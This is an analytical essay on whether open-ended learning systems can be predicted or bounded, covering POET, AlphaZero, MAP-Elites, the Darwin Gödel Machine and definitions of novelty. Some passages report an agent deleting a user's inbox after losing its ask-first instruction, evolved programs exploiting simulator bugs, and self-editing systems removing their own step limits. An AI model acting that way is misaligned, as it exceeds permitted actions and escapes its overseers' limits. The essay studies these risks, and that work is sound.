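# Creativity and Predictability in Open-Ended Learning Systems

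## What open-ended learning systems are, and the argument that they cannot be predicted

An open-ended learning system is a computer program that keeps producing things that are new to the people watching it and that those people can still learn from. Researchers call these products *artifacts*. They may be game strategies, robot controllers, obstacle courses, proofs or other programs. The *observer* is whoever is watching and trying to predict the next artifact. The field takes biological evolution as its model, because evolution has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. The study of open-endedness began in artificial life, a small field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software, and has since spread into mainstream machine learning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as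 open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to that observer, and later authors have adopted this definition.

The same property is a reason for alarm. If the whole purpose of a system is to surprise, it seems to follow that nobody can predict what it will produce or rule anything out. This argument is hard to assess without some idea of how these systems work.

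### How the systems work

Many open-ended learning systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the *agent*) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its *policy*. For example, a simulated two-legged walker might have to cross an obstacle course. It earns points for moving forward, loses a small number for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. One way to train it, without specifying how it should move its legs, is to make many slightly altered copies of its controller, score each copy, and shift the controller towards the alterations that scored well.

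In *self-play* the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opposition gets stronger as the agent does. The standard example is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of chess and started its neural network from random values. For any position the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. Before moving, the program searches many continuations, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability and that it has explored little so far. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result *z* (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p*, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The network thus learns to predict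 both the result and the move probabilities that the search would produce. The updated network then plays the next games. After four hours, with some 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and the fully trained version lost no games in a 100-game match against it. AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings.

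*Evolutionary search* makes random changes (mutations) to a population of candidates, tests the results and breeds from the better ones. It tends to get stuck on designs that no small change improves, even though they may be poor. One remedy is to keep an archive of earlier candidates. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores scores and selects candidates to reproduce only for behaving differently from those in the archive. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduces MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses both an archive and a score. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and the program divides the possible combinations into a grid. It then picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the design in it and measures the offspring. If the score is speed, the program stores the offspring in the cell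 for its height and weight when that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. The archive matters because the ancestors of a good design, which researchers call *stepping stones*, often look nothing like it.

AlphaZero always plays the same game, and a MAP-Elites robot always runs on the same ground. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that also invents the problems. POET starts with one walker on flat ground. It mutates the terrain to create courses with gaps, stumps and rough surfaces, and trains a separate walker on each. From time to time it tests every walker on every other course and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. To exclude courses that are too hard or too easy, POET admits a new one only if its starting walker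 scores between 50 and 300, where 230 counts as solving the course.

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, each with a single type of obstacle, and trained new walkers directly on them, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. Walkers trained on a hand-planned sequence of increasingly hard courses often solved the easiest class of POET's courses but failed on the harder ones. When the researchers switched off the exchange of walkers, POET never solved a course in the hardest class.

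In POET, a walker on flat ground settled into a crouching gait. POET moved its descendant to a course with stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with the croucher's 309. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no way to predict where and when stepping stones emerge. Their experiments bear on this only indirectly, because they tested whether more direct routes to the same skills would work and did not include any attempt at forecasting. The set-up also had a built-in maximum for every obstacle, so POET could eventually run out of harder courses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

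Later work uses language models. One old difficulty was that a rich environment contains infinitely many tasks, most of them dull. An agent could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, learning something each time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by asking a language model which tasks a human would find interesting. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the archive idea to programs that rewrite their own code. It began with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. At each step the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 steps the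 score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

This system's underlying language model stayed frozen throughout, as did the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The gains came from better tools and workflows around the model. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the procedure for generating modifications can also be modified.

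### Directed and open-ended search

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe most machine learning as *directed search*, in which a designer writes a formal objective, such as accuracy in classifying pictures, and an optimizer adjusts the program's parameters to improve it. In *open-ended search*, the designer sets incentives and starting conditions without formally specifying the product, and hopes that something valuable will turn up among many different results. They compare this role to that of an economic regulator or an organisation that allocates research funds.

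They distinguish three things that stay close together in directed search. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter really wants, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. When the system produces agents that themselves learn, the *agent incentives* are whatever those agents come to pursue. They use evolution as an example. Suppose its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet evolution produced human intelligence. Humans in turn seek food, sex and much else that once promoted reproduction, and many of them use birth control.

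A typical safety researcher would count that last gap as a failure, since the agents no longer pursue what the search rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues regard it as the source of nearly everything of moral worth in human life. They do not conclude that such gaps are safe in machines, but they argue that someone running an open-ended search may sometimes want its products to develop beyond the incentives that produced them, which is hard to reconcile with trying to tie a system firmly to an objective.

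Open-ended systems can still have objectives. POET has no overall target, but each walker in it optimizes an ordinary reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents partly by their benchmark scores. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended because its successive policies kept surprising expert players who had studied the earlier ones, even though it had the definite objective of winning the game. So "open-ended" cannot simply mean "without an objective", and arguments that infer one from the other need scrutiny.

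### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to explain how open-ended search bears on the problems that AI safety researchers study. They describe a basic tension between creativity and control, and ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They write that one might doubt this because the parts of such a system evolve in response to one another, small differences compound, and the order of events matters a great deal. The designer controls the starting conditions, but these are so far from the eventual products that it may seem intractable to predict the effects of even a subtle change to them.

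Despite their doubts, Ecoffet and colleagues hope there may be higher-level regularities in open-ended search that form "predictable and exploitable attractors". An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a process tends towards from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If open-ended searches have attractors, an observer might be able to predict roughly where a run will end without being able to predict its path. Experiments are needed to test whether repeated runs do end in similar places, and they found the evidence from biology mixed.

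Their evidence about control is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and nothing to solve the original problem. These examples all involve interventions in living populations, and it is unclear how far they apply to software. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and say the field is too young for firm conclusions.

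Later papers make the claim more firmly. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and treat how a human could steer one as an unsolved question. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further and call such systems "intrinsically unpredictable". They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and argue from its novelty half that if there is always a later artifact that today's observer would find harder to predict, then unpredictability is inherent in the system and no better method will remove it. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least lets an observer expect high-scoring behaviour to be more likely than low-scoring behaviour. They say open-ended AI lacks such a stabilising objective, but the definition they adopt includes AlphaGo,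 which has one, so the contrast holds for only some open-ended systems.

They also cite an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that was working through a user's email and had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The incident is weak support for intrinsic unpredictability because the cause was a lost instruction, not the agent producing anything novel. Sheth and colleagues themselves present current agents as precursors of open-ended AI, and most of their case rests on the definition of open-ended AI.

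### The argument in four steps

Put together, the worry comes to this:

1. Designers build an open-ended system to keep surprising its observers.
2. Whatever surprises an observer is something that the observer did not forecast.
3. What nobody can forecast, nobody can bound.
4. So nobody can forecast or bound the system's outputs in advance.

Here, to *bound* an output means to name a limit it will not cross, such as a limit on the computing power the system uses or the score it reaches.

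Step 1 describes an ambition that the builders state openly. Wang and colleagues ask whether a process like POET could go on forever, given enough computation. Step 2 is nearly true by the definition of "surprise". The argument then moves from what an observer *did not* forecast to what nobody *can* forecast, and that move needs a reason. Sheth and colleagues offer the definition of novelty, while Ecoffet and colleagues, in their more doubtful passages, point to the way complex systems magnify small differences. If the definition justifies the move, it makes forecasting impossible for anyone in the position it describes, while sensitivity to small differences may only make forecasting very hard or mean that it takes very large resources.

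Step 3 moves the argument from forecasting to safety, and it has the fewest declared supporters. Ecoffet and colleagues come closest when they wonder whether constraint is possible at all, but they leave the question open. Sheth and colleagues do not hold step 3 in this form. They list the claim that open-ended systems are too hard to constrain among the views opposed to theirs, and they propose constraints of their own, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how much one artifact may differ from the last, and setting rules that the system must never break. Still, readers who have accepted steps 1 and 2 easily accept step 3 as well, because "we have no idea what it will do next" sounds like "it could do anything".

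The argument bears on whether anyone can show that such a system is safe before switching it on. Safety evidence usually comes from testing a version of a product and then releasing that version. An open-ended system keeps changing, so the version tested is not the one that will be running a month later. Sheth and colleagues describe this as a failure of certification over time, in which an observer's estimate of expected harm can be below an acceptable threshold for artifacts in the near future but above it for later ones. Their example is a system that makes mostly benign scientific discoveries, but one of them opens the way to a dangerous biological agent.

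If all four steps hold, testing beforehand could not support any promise about the system's later output, and its operators could only watch it as it runs and intervene. Sheth and colleagues recommend this kind of oversight, with lightweight automatic monitors screening everything and passing doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. It works best when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice, and much less well when a single artifact does the damage, because stopping the system does not take back a discovery that has already spread.

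If step 3 fails, a designer might be able to guarantee that certain things will never happen without knowing what will happen, even if steps 1 and 2 hold. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a small test of this as a research problem, though they did not run it. Novelty search would have to discover as many new ways of moving about as it can without ever trying a policy that crashes into a wall.

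## Forecasts, bounds and invariants as different kinds of prediction

The worry about open-ended systems rests on an inference from "nobody forecast this" to "nobody can set a limit on it". Whether that inference is valid depends on what counts as a forecast. People make at least four kinds of claim about what a system will do, and one kind can be infeasible to make while another is easy.

| Kind of claim | Its form | Example, for a system that writes programs |
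|---|---|---|
| Exact forecast | Which artifact, and when | The 500th program will be this one, character for character |
| Statistical forecast | How likely, or how much on average | There is a 30% chance that the 500th program sorts lists correctly |
| Bound | Never more than | None of the first 500 programs will run for more than a million steps |
| Invariant | Always | No program that the system ever produces will open a network connection |

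*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes invariants as properties shown by induction to hold in all reachable states. The proof shows that the property is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves it, so it remains true after any number of steps. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a dark square stays on dark squares for the whole game because it only moves diagonally. This is true whatever strategy AlphaZero discovers.

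### Which claims imply which

An observer who can forecast the system's 500th program exactly can run and study it, and so learn anything else about it. That forecast gives no information about the 501st program. To show by exact forecasts that a property always holds, the observer would have to forecast every program the system will ever write.

A bound gives part of a statistical forecast, since it sets the probability of any value above the limit to zero but does not specify how values are distributed below it. Bounds and invariants can often be translated into each other. A limit of a million steps can be stated as a property that every program has, and "never opens a connection" can be stated as a limit of zero connections. However, an invariant has no time limit and rests on the step-by-step argument, whereas a bound may hold only up to some horizon and may rest on something else, such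 as how much electricity a building can draw.

Statistical forecasts rarely bound the worst case. If programs take 1,000 steps on average, at most one in 1,000 can take a million steps or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1,000. But the average doesn't limit how long the slowest program can run.

The claims also differ in what evidence could refute them. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, consider an observer who watches a system answer requests forever. One slow response refutes the claim that no response ever takes more than ten ticks. No finite amount of watching can refute a claim about the average response time over the whole infinite run, because the rest of the run could still bring the average to any value. A monitor can therefore detect the first violation of a "never" claim, but only after it happens. Confirming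 such a claim in advance requires knowing the rules that govern the system.

### A worked example: programs in a limited interpreter

Suppose a system evolves programs to solve some task. The programs run only inside an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out one at a time. This interpreter stops every program after one million steps, and its instruction set has no instructions for using a network.

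Nobody can predict which program will win. With eight instructions to choose from, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs that are 100 instructions long, and which ones the search visits depends on random mutations. Researchers could still make a statistical forecast by using a few hundred runs to estimate how often the search succeeds and how long it takes. Each program's run time is bounded at one million steps. Total run time is bounded only if the number of programs is also limited. A million programs, for example, can use at most 10¹² steps. The programs also never use the network, which is an invariant because no sequence of instructions can open a connection. A designer can establish the bounds and the invariant without reading any evolved program.

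Becker and Gottschlich (2017) built a system much like this in *AI Programmer*, which evolved programs in a language of eight instructions. They were concerned that a program evolved for a higher score might overwrite critical system files or flood a network, so they wrote their own interpreter with no instructions for file or network access. Early generations often contained infinite loops, but a limit on the number of instructions executed guarantees that every program stops.

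In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let programs rewrite themselves and each other. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 characters each, then repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated the halves again. Although there was no score to maximise, self-copying programs appeared and became established within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The interpreter stopped each execution after it had read 8,192 characters. Programs could not change this limit, because it was in the interpreter and they could write only to their shared strip of characters.

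This system also shows how regular an unpredictable process can be. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for self-copying programs and found that the first one appeared after about 2.5 million interactions, on average over 100 runs. When they instead drew programs at random, about one in 29 million could copy itself. This rate gives a forecast of the waiting time, with about a 37% chance of finding no self-copying program in the first 29 million draws and about a 5% chance of finding none in the first 87 million. It does not help predict which self-copying program will be found first.

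The guarantees in the interpreter example hold only if the interpreter is correct and nothing the system does can alter it. Either condition can fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolution exploited flaws in simulators. In one, the simulator used shorter time steps for creatures with more cells, and the creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them long time steps and unrealistic physics. A search that tries millions of variants is good at finding cases the programmer forgot. A system that edits its own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, could break the second condition. If the step limit is in a file that the system may edit, then removing the limit is a permitted step and the induction fails. Techniques such as shielding, which rejects unsafe actions before they take effect, can enforce limits on a system that learns.

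A guarantee can also stop holding when an artifact leaves the system. AI Programmer includes a compiler that turns evolved programs into ordinary executable files. These files run without the interpreter, so its step count does not apply to them.

### Predicting a property instead of the artifact

Very often, people don't need to predict a system's exact output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants the speech to be original, so predicting its words would defeat the purpose, but it also wants to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy. The paper proposes that researchers predict indicators such as safety and performance rather than the full behaviour.

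Information theory gives a way to measure how much easier this can be. Suppose that a system is about to produce one of 1,024 artifacts, all equally likely, and that exactly one of them is harmful. Naming the artifact takes 10 bits, the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. Now replace the artifact with a flag that reads "harmful" or "harmless". Its average information content is

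(1/1,024) × log₂ 1,024 + (1,023/1,024) × log₂ (1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits,

roughly a nine-hundredth as much. No property of an artifact can carry more uncertainty than the artifact itself, and a property that is nearly always the same carries almost none. The calculation assumes that the observer knows which artifact is the harmful one. Where that takes a laboratory test or a year of study, the flag may hold little information and still be expensive to read.

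Risk can also be high when uncertainty is low. An observer who predicts "no harm" for each draw will be right 99.9% of the time, but the chance of at least one harmful artifact in 1,000 independent draws is about 62%. Severity matters too, because Sheth and colleagues use a safety threshold that applies to expected harm. If the one harmful artifact would cost a billion pounds, the expected cost of a single draw is nearly a million pounds, even if the observer is confident that the draw will be harmless.

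### Calibration and sharpness

Statistical forecasts can be judged separately on calibration and sharpness. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecast is *sharp* if it is concentrated, which for a yes-or-no event means a probability near 0 or 1. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that sharpness, unlike calibration, is a feature of the forecast alone. A forecaster can therefore be perfectly sharp by guessing 0 or 1 for every yes-or-no event.

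Self-copying programs became established in 400 of the 1,000 runs of the soup. A forecaster who gives every run a 40% chance is calibrated but does not distinguish between runs. A second forecaster might find an early sign that splits the runs into two halves, and give one half a 70% chance and the other a 10% chance. If 350 runs in the first half and 50 in the second succeed, both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is sharper. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.15. According to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), forecasters commonly aim to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, for forecasts with a suitable form of calibration,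 reducing the error is equivalent to increasing the sharpness.

Average scores can hide rare disasters, though. In the example with 1,024 artifacts, a forecaster who always puts the chance of harm at zero gets a Brier score within 0.1% of one who correctly says 1 in 1,024, even though the difference between those forecasts is critical for safety.

Forecasts usually become less sharp the further ahead they look. *Radar Maxima* (2025) reports this for midday forecasts of heavy rain at 399 weather stations in 2024. A prediction based on an invariant stays equally sharp at any horizon. If the interpreter has no way to reach a network, the correct probability of network use is zero for the next program and for the billionth.

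### Unpredictable to whom

Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that claims about predictability are entirely conditional on the information available, a qualification people usually leave out. They write about social science, where models predict life outcomes poorly from ordinary survey data. Part of the error comes from missing measurements, badly constructed variables and imperfect models, which better research can fix. The rest is real randomness. Researchers cannot tell from a large error how much comes from each source, so a failure to predict does not show that an outcome is unpredictable. Predictability also depends on the time horizon and the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and whether someone will have a child than when.

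Their argument also gives no reason to expect that better data will always help. It concerns outcomes whose causes nobody fully knows, whereas people who build a system know some of its rules exactly and can sometimes prove things about it that no survey could establish.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a given family can achieve for a given horizon, within a given budget of resources such as computing power, memory or data. Even the best predictor may have some error. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, nobody who sees only the record of past tosses can get the expected Brier score below 0.21. For a fully deterministic system, the error would fall to zero if every computable predictor were allowed, though finding the right one may be infeasible in practice.

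How predictable the soup is depends on the observer. Its randomness came from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. An outsider can say only that a run has a 40% chance of success. Someone with the seed, the code and enough computing time can run a copy first and learn every program in advance. Using "unpredictable" without reference to an observer requires considering every possible observer. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) does so by calling a physical system predictable if some technology allowed by the laws of physics could obtain well-calibrated probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it. Being surprised by a program is very weak evidence about predictability in that sense.

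Knowledge of bounds also depends on the observer. Someone who has watched 10,000 evolved programs, none of which used a network, can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of network use is below about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that every program independently has the same chance of using one, and there is little reason to believe this of an open-ended system, because its later programs may be of a different kind. Someone who has checked that the interpreter has no network instructions knows that the rate is zero without assuming this.

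### Whether the unforecastable is unboundable

The third step of the argument against predictability was that nobody can bound what nobody can forecast. If "forecast" means an exact forecast, this is false, and the interpreter is a counterexample. The mistake is called denying the antecedent. Anyone who could name every artifact could work out the bounds, but it does not follow that people who cannot name the artifacts cannot know any bounds. For example, nobody can name next week's winning lottery numbers, but we know that none of them will be 50 if the balls are numbered 1 to 49.

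If "forecast" instead covers all four kinds of claim, the step becomes true but trivial, because bounds are then among the things nobody can forecast. The earlier steps also no longer support it, since they show only that the observer did not foresee a particular artifact. A programmer may be astonished by the winning program but not surprised that it stopped within a million steps.

Sheth and colleagues use novelty to make a more careful version of this argument, in which falling predictability makes the observer less able to anticipate harm. But in the interpreter, programs can become ever less probable to the observer while the probability of network use stays at zero. Their inference therefore also needs the premise that harm depends on the details the observer cannot predict. They accept something similar about alignment, saying that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that alignment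 checks fail over time, because that conclusion also requires a notion of human values.

A program with no network access can still print text, and if the text describes how to make a pathogen, the harm comes from what a reader does with it. Some of the constraints that Sheth and colleagues propose also weaken with time. If a budget limits only how far each artifact may differ from the last, 1,000 small changes in the same direction can add up to one 1,000 times as large. Keeping exploration within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe prevents this drift, but rules out everything beyond that distance.

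Bounds are easy to find if the system does not have to be useful. For example, an interpreter that stops every program after zero steps is safe. It is harder to find a bound that excludes the harm and still lets the system discover something. Proving an invariant requires defining the harm as a property of the system's states and showing that no permitted step leads to it. For opening a network connection, this means checking a list of instructions, but it is hard to see how to define helping someone make a pathogen in this way.

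## Whether defining novelty as unpredictability rules out a predictable open-ended system

Sheth and colleagues call open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable because they adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires artifacts to become harder to predict. If the definition is the only reason, a predictable open-ended system is a contradiction in terms, and no research could produce one.

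### The definition

Suppose that a system produces artifacts one after another, and an observer has seen the first *t* of them. The observer uses a statistical model to predict some later artifact, number *T*. The *loss*, written ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how far off the prediction is. Hughes and colleagues average the loss over the system's randomness, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of the system, and write the average as E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

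- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- *Learnability*: for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In the novelty condition, the observer stops learning at time *t* and tries to predict every later artifact. For each of these artifacts, an even later one has a higher expected loss. The expected losses therefore have no maximum, but they can still have an upper bound. For example, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on has no largest entry but never reaches 1.

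In the learnability condition, the artifact being predicted stays the same while the observer sees more of the history. Each additional artifact the observer sees must improve its prediction of every later one. This is strict, since a single artifact that didn't improve the observer's predictions would break the condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more practical version, in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the history grows.

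Neither condition stops an observer who keeps watching from predicting the next artifact well. The novelty condition applies only to an observer who has stopped learning.

Hughes and colleagues call a system *infinitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions on any timescale, and *finitely* open-ended with horizon τ if it meets them for *t* and *T* below τ. Their example of a finitely open-ended system is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's neural network is not large enough.

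Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two noisy televisions. The first shows uniform random noise. Nobody can predict its next picture, but once the observer has learned that all pictures are equally likely, the expected loss is the same for every later picture. It therefore fails the novelty condition and is not open-ended. On the second, someone periodically switches to a new channel with an arbitrary kind of noise. This keeps surprising the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so it fails the learnability condition. They also exclude language models trained on a fixed dataset, at least for any observer who can model that dataset.

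So being novel in this sense is different from being impossible to forecast exactly. The first television is as hard to forecast exactly as anything could be, but it is not novel.

### Who is surprised, and by what

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable but cannot learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them but is not surprised. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised and learns something, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

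They make the same point about Go. Imagine an oracle that knows the optimal strategy and tries to predict how often each version of AlphaZero would win against it. The oracle never finds any version novel, so AlphaZero is not open-ended for it. AlphaZero becomes novel to an average human player earlier in training than to an expert. At some point it also stops being learnable for the average player, who cannot work out how to improve by studying such an unusual style.

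The oracle predicts a win rate but may not know which move AlphaZero will play next, so the choice of loss matters as much as the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues say that the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer chooses to learn about. They require only that the observer fix the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others and call the system open-ended because of those.

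This restriction still allows an observer to choose a loss that concerns only safety. For example, an observer who knows that the interpreter has no instructions for using a network, and who predicts only whether each program will open a network connection, has zero loss for every program, so the system is not novel to that observer. Another observer who tries to predict the text of the programs may find the same system open-ended.

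The definition also can't be used to show that a system like the soup of self-copying programs is unpredictable to everyone, since someone with its seed could run a copy first. Hughes and colleagues accept that their definition is as subjective as predictability itself. They suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, if "reasonable" means approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity.

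These cases show that one observer can predict what another cannot, and that an observer can predict one property of a system but not another. They do not settle whether one observer, using one loss, can find a system open-ended and still predict much about it.

### Two predictable open-ended systems

The next two examples are calculations from the formulas and don't come from a paper. In both, the observer knows the system's rules, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the artifact.

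The first is a *random walk*. A walker starts at zero and tosses a coin at each tick to decide whether to move one step up or one step down. The artifact is the walker's position. Since up and down are equally likely, the observer's best prediction of any later position is the current one. Each step adds 1 to the average squared error, so

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*.

The random walk is novel because predicting one step further ahead raises the loss by 1, and learnable because seeing one more position lowers the loss by 1. It is therefore infinitely open-ended under the definition.

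The observer can still predict a lot about the walker. The standard deviation of its position after 100 steps is √100 = 10, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the walker will be within 19.6 of its current position with a probability of about 95%. It will certainly be within 100. After an even number of steps, it is always at an even number. The forecast becomes less precise further ahead, and at 10,000 steps the 95% range is ±196. Over unlimited time, the walker goes beyond any fixed limit.

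The second example does have permanent limits. A switch shows either +1 or −1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each tick. If it shows +1 now, its average value one tick later is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its average value *k* ticks later is 0.8^*k*. That average is the observer's best prediction, and the expected loss is

E[ℓ(*t*, *t* + *k*)] = 1 − 0.8^(2*k*).

The loss is 0.36 when predicting one tick ahead and 0.89 when predicting five ticks ahead. It keeps rising towards 1 without ever reaching it, so the switch is novel. The switch is also learnable, because a more recent observation always lowers the loss. Yet it has only two possible outputs, and the observer knows both from the start. Someone who keeps watching can predict the next output with 90% accuracy forever.

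A system can meet both conditions even while its changes shrink toward zero. If the walker's first step has length 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the expected loss still rises with *T* and falls with *t*. But all the walker's later positions lie within a millionth of its position at step 20.

Under this definition, a system cannot be open-ended to an observer who can forecast every artifact exactly, because that observer's loss would always be zero and no artifact could be harder to predict than another. "Predictable open-ended system" is therefore a contradiction only if "predictable" means that the same observer, using the same loss, can forecast everything exactly. The definition is compatible with statistical forecasts, bounds and invariants, but these may not be available for a particular system. The observer in these examples knows the rules, which are very simple.

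### The compression version

Hughes and colleagues give a second version of the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that it is equivalent to the first under appropriate conditions. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of 0s and 1s, using a code that depends on the history seen so far. The system is novel if, for any fixed history, there is a later artifact that needs a longer string. It is learnable if each extra artifact the observer sees shortens the string for every later one.

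Taken as written, this version excludes both the switch and the random walk. The switch isn't novel, because its two outputs have at most two code lengths and no artifact can exceed the longer one. The walk isn't learnable. Learnability requires each observation to shorten the string for artifact *T* by at least one bit, so for an observer who has seen only one artifact, that string must be at least *T* − 2 bits long. But the walker keeps returning to the same positions, however large *T* becomes, and each position's string has a fixed length for that observer, so it is eventually too short.

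A system can pass the compression test and still be predictable in important ways. Let artifact *T* be a record of the first *T* tosses of a fair coin. An observer who has seen *t* tosses needs *T* − *t* more bits to write down artifact *T*, so both conditions hold. But the observer already knows how long every future artifact will be, and that each will begin with the whole of the previous one.

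Under the compression version, a system that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is novel, even though the observer knows every number in advance. This is because the code doesn't depend on the order in which artifacts appear, and infinitely many numbers need ever longer strings.

### From improbable artifacts to unforeseen harm

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier statement of their position, that novelty makes it difficult to anticipate whether future artifacts will be safe, and that this undermines risk management. They reason that a lower loss on an artifact corresponds to a higher predicted probability for it, so novelty implies that there is always a later artifact to which the observer gives a lower probability, on average. Their example is again a system for scientific discovery, which might come up with the recipe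 for a dangerous virus.

If the loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened, then a higher loss on a single artifact means a lower probability. This need not hold for averages. Suppose the observer knows that tomorrow's artifact is equally likely to be either of two things. The expected loss is 1 bit and the average probability given to the actual artifact is 0.5. Suppose the observer also knows that next week's artifact has an 80% chance of being one particular thing, with the other 20% spread evenly over 1,024 others. The expected loss rises to 2.7 bits, but the average probability also rises, to 0.64. This is a fairly minor problem, because Sheth and colleagues could state their argument in terms of loss alone.

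The more serious gap, between improbable artifacts and harmful ones, appears in the switch as well as the interpreter. The average probability that the observer gives to the actual output falls from 0.82 one tick ahead towards 0.5 further ahead, as Sheth and colleagues' inequality requires, but the probability of harm stays at zero if both outputs are harmless.

Their inference is much stronger if the observer learns about safety only by examining outputs one at a time. Suppose someone has checked every position from −19 to +19 in the random walk, found them harmless, and knows nothing about the rest. After 100 steps, the walker has a 94% chance of being at a checked position, so the probability of harm is at most 6%. After 10,000 steps, that chance is only about 15%, and the probability of harm could be as high as 85%. The walk follows the same rule throughout, but a growing share of its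 likely positions is unexamined. I think this is the best case for the inference, and it fits the virus example well, because nobody has a simple test that separates dangerous recipes from safe ones. With the switch, someone can easily check both outputs. The strength of the inference depends mainly on whether the observer knows something that is true of all possible outputs or only of the ones already examined.

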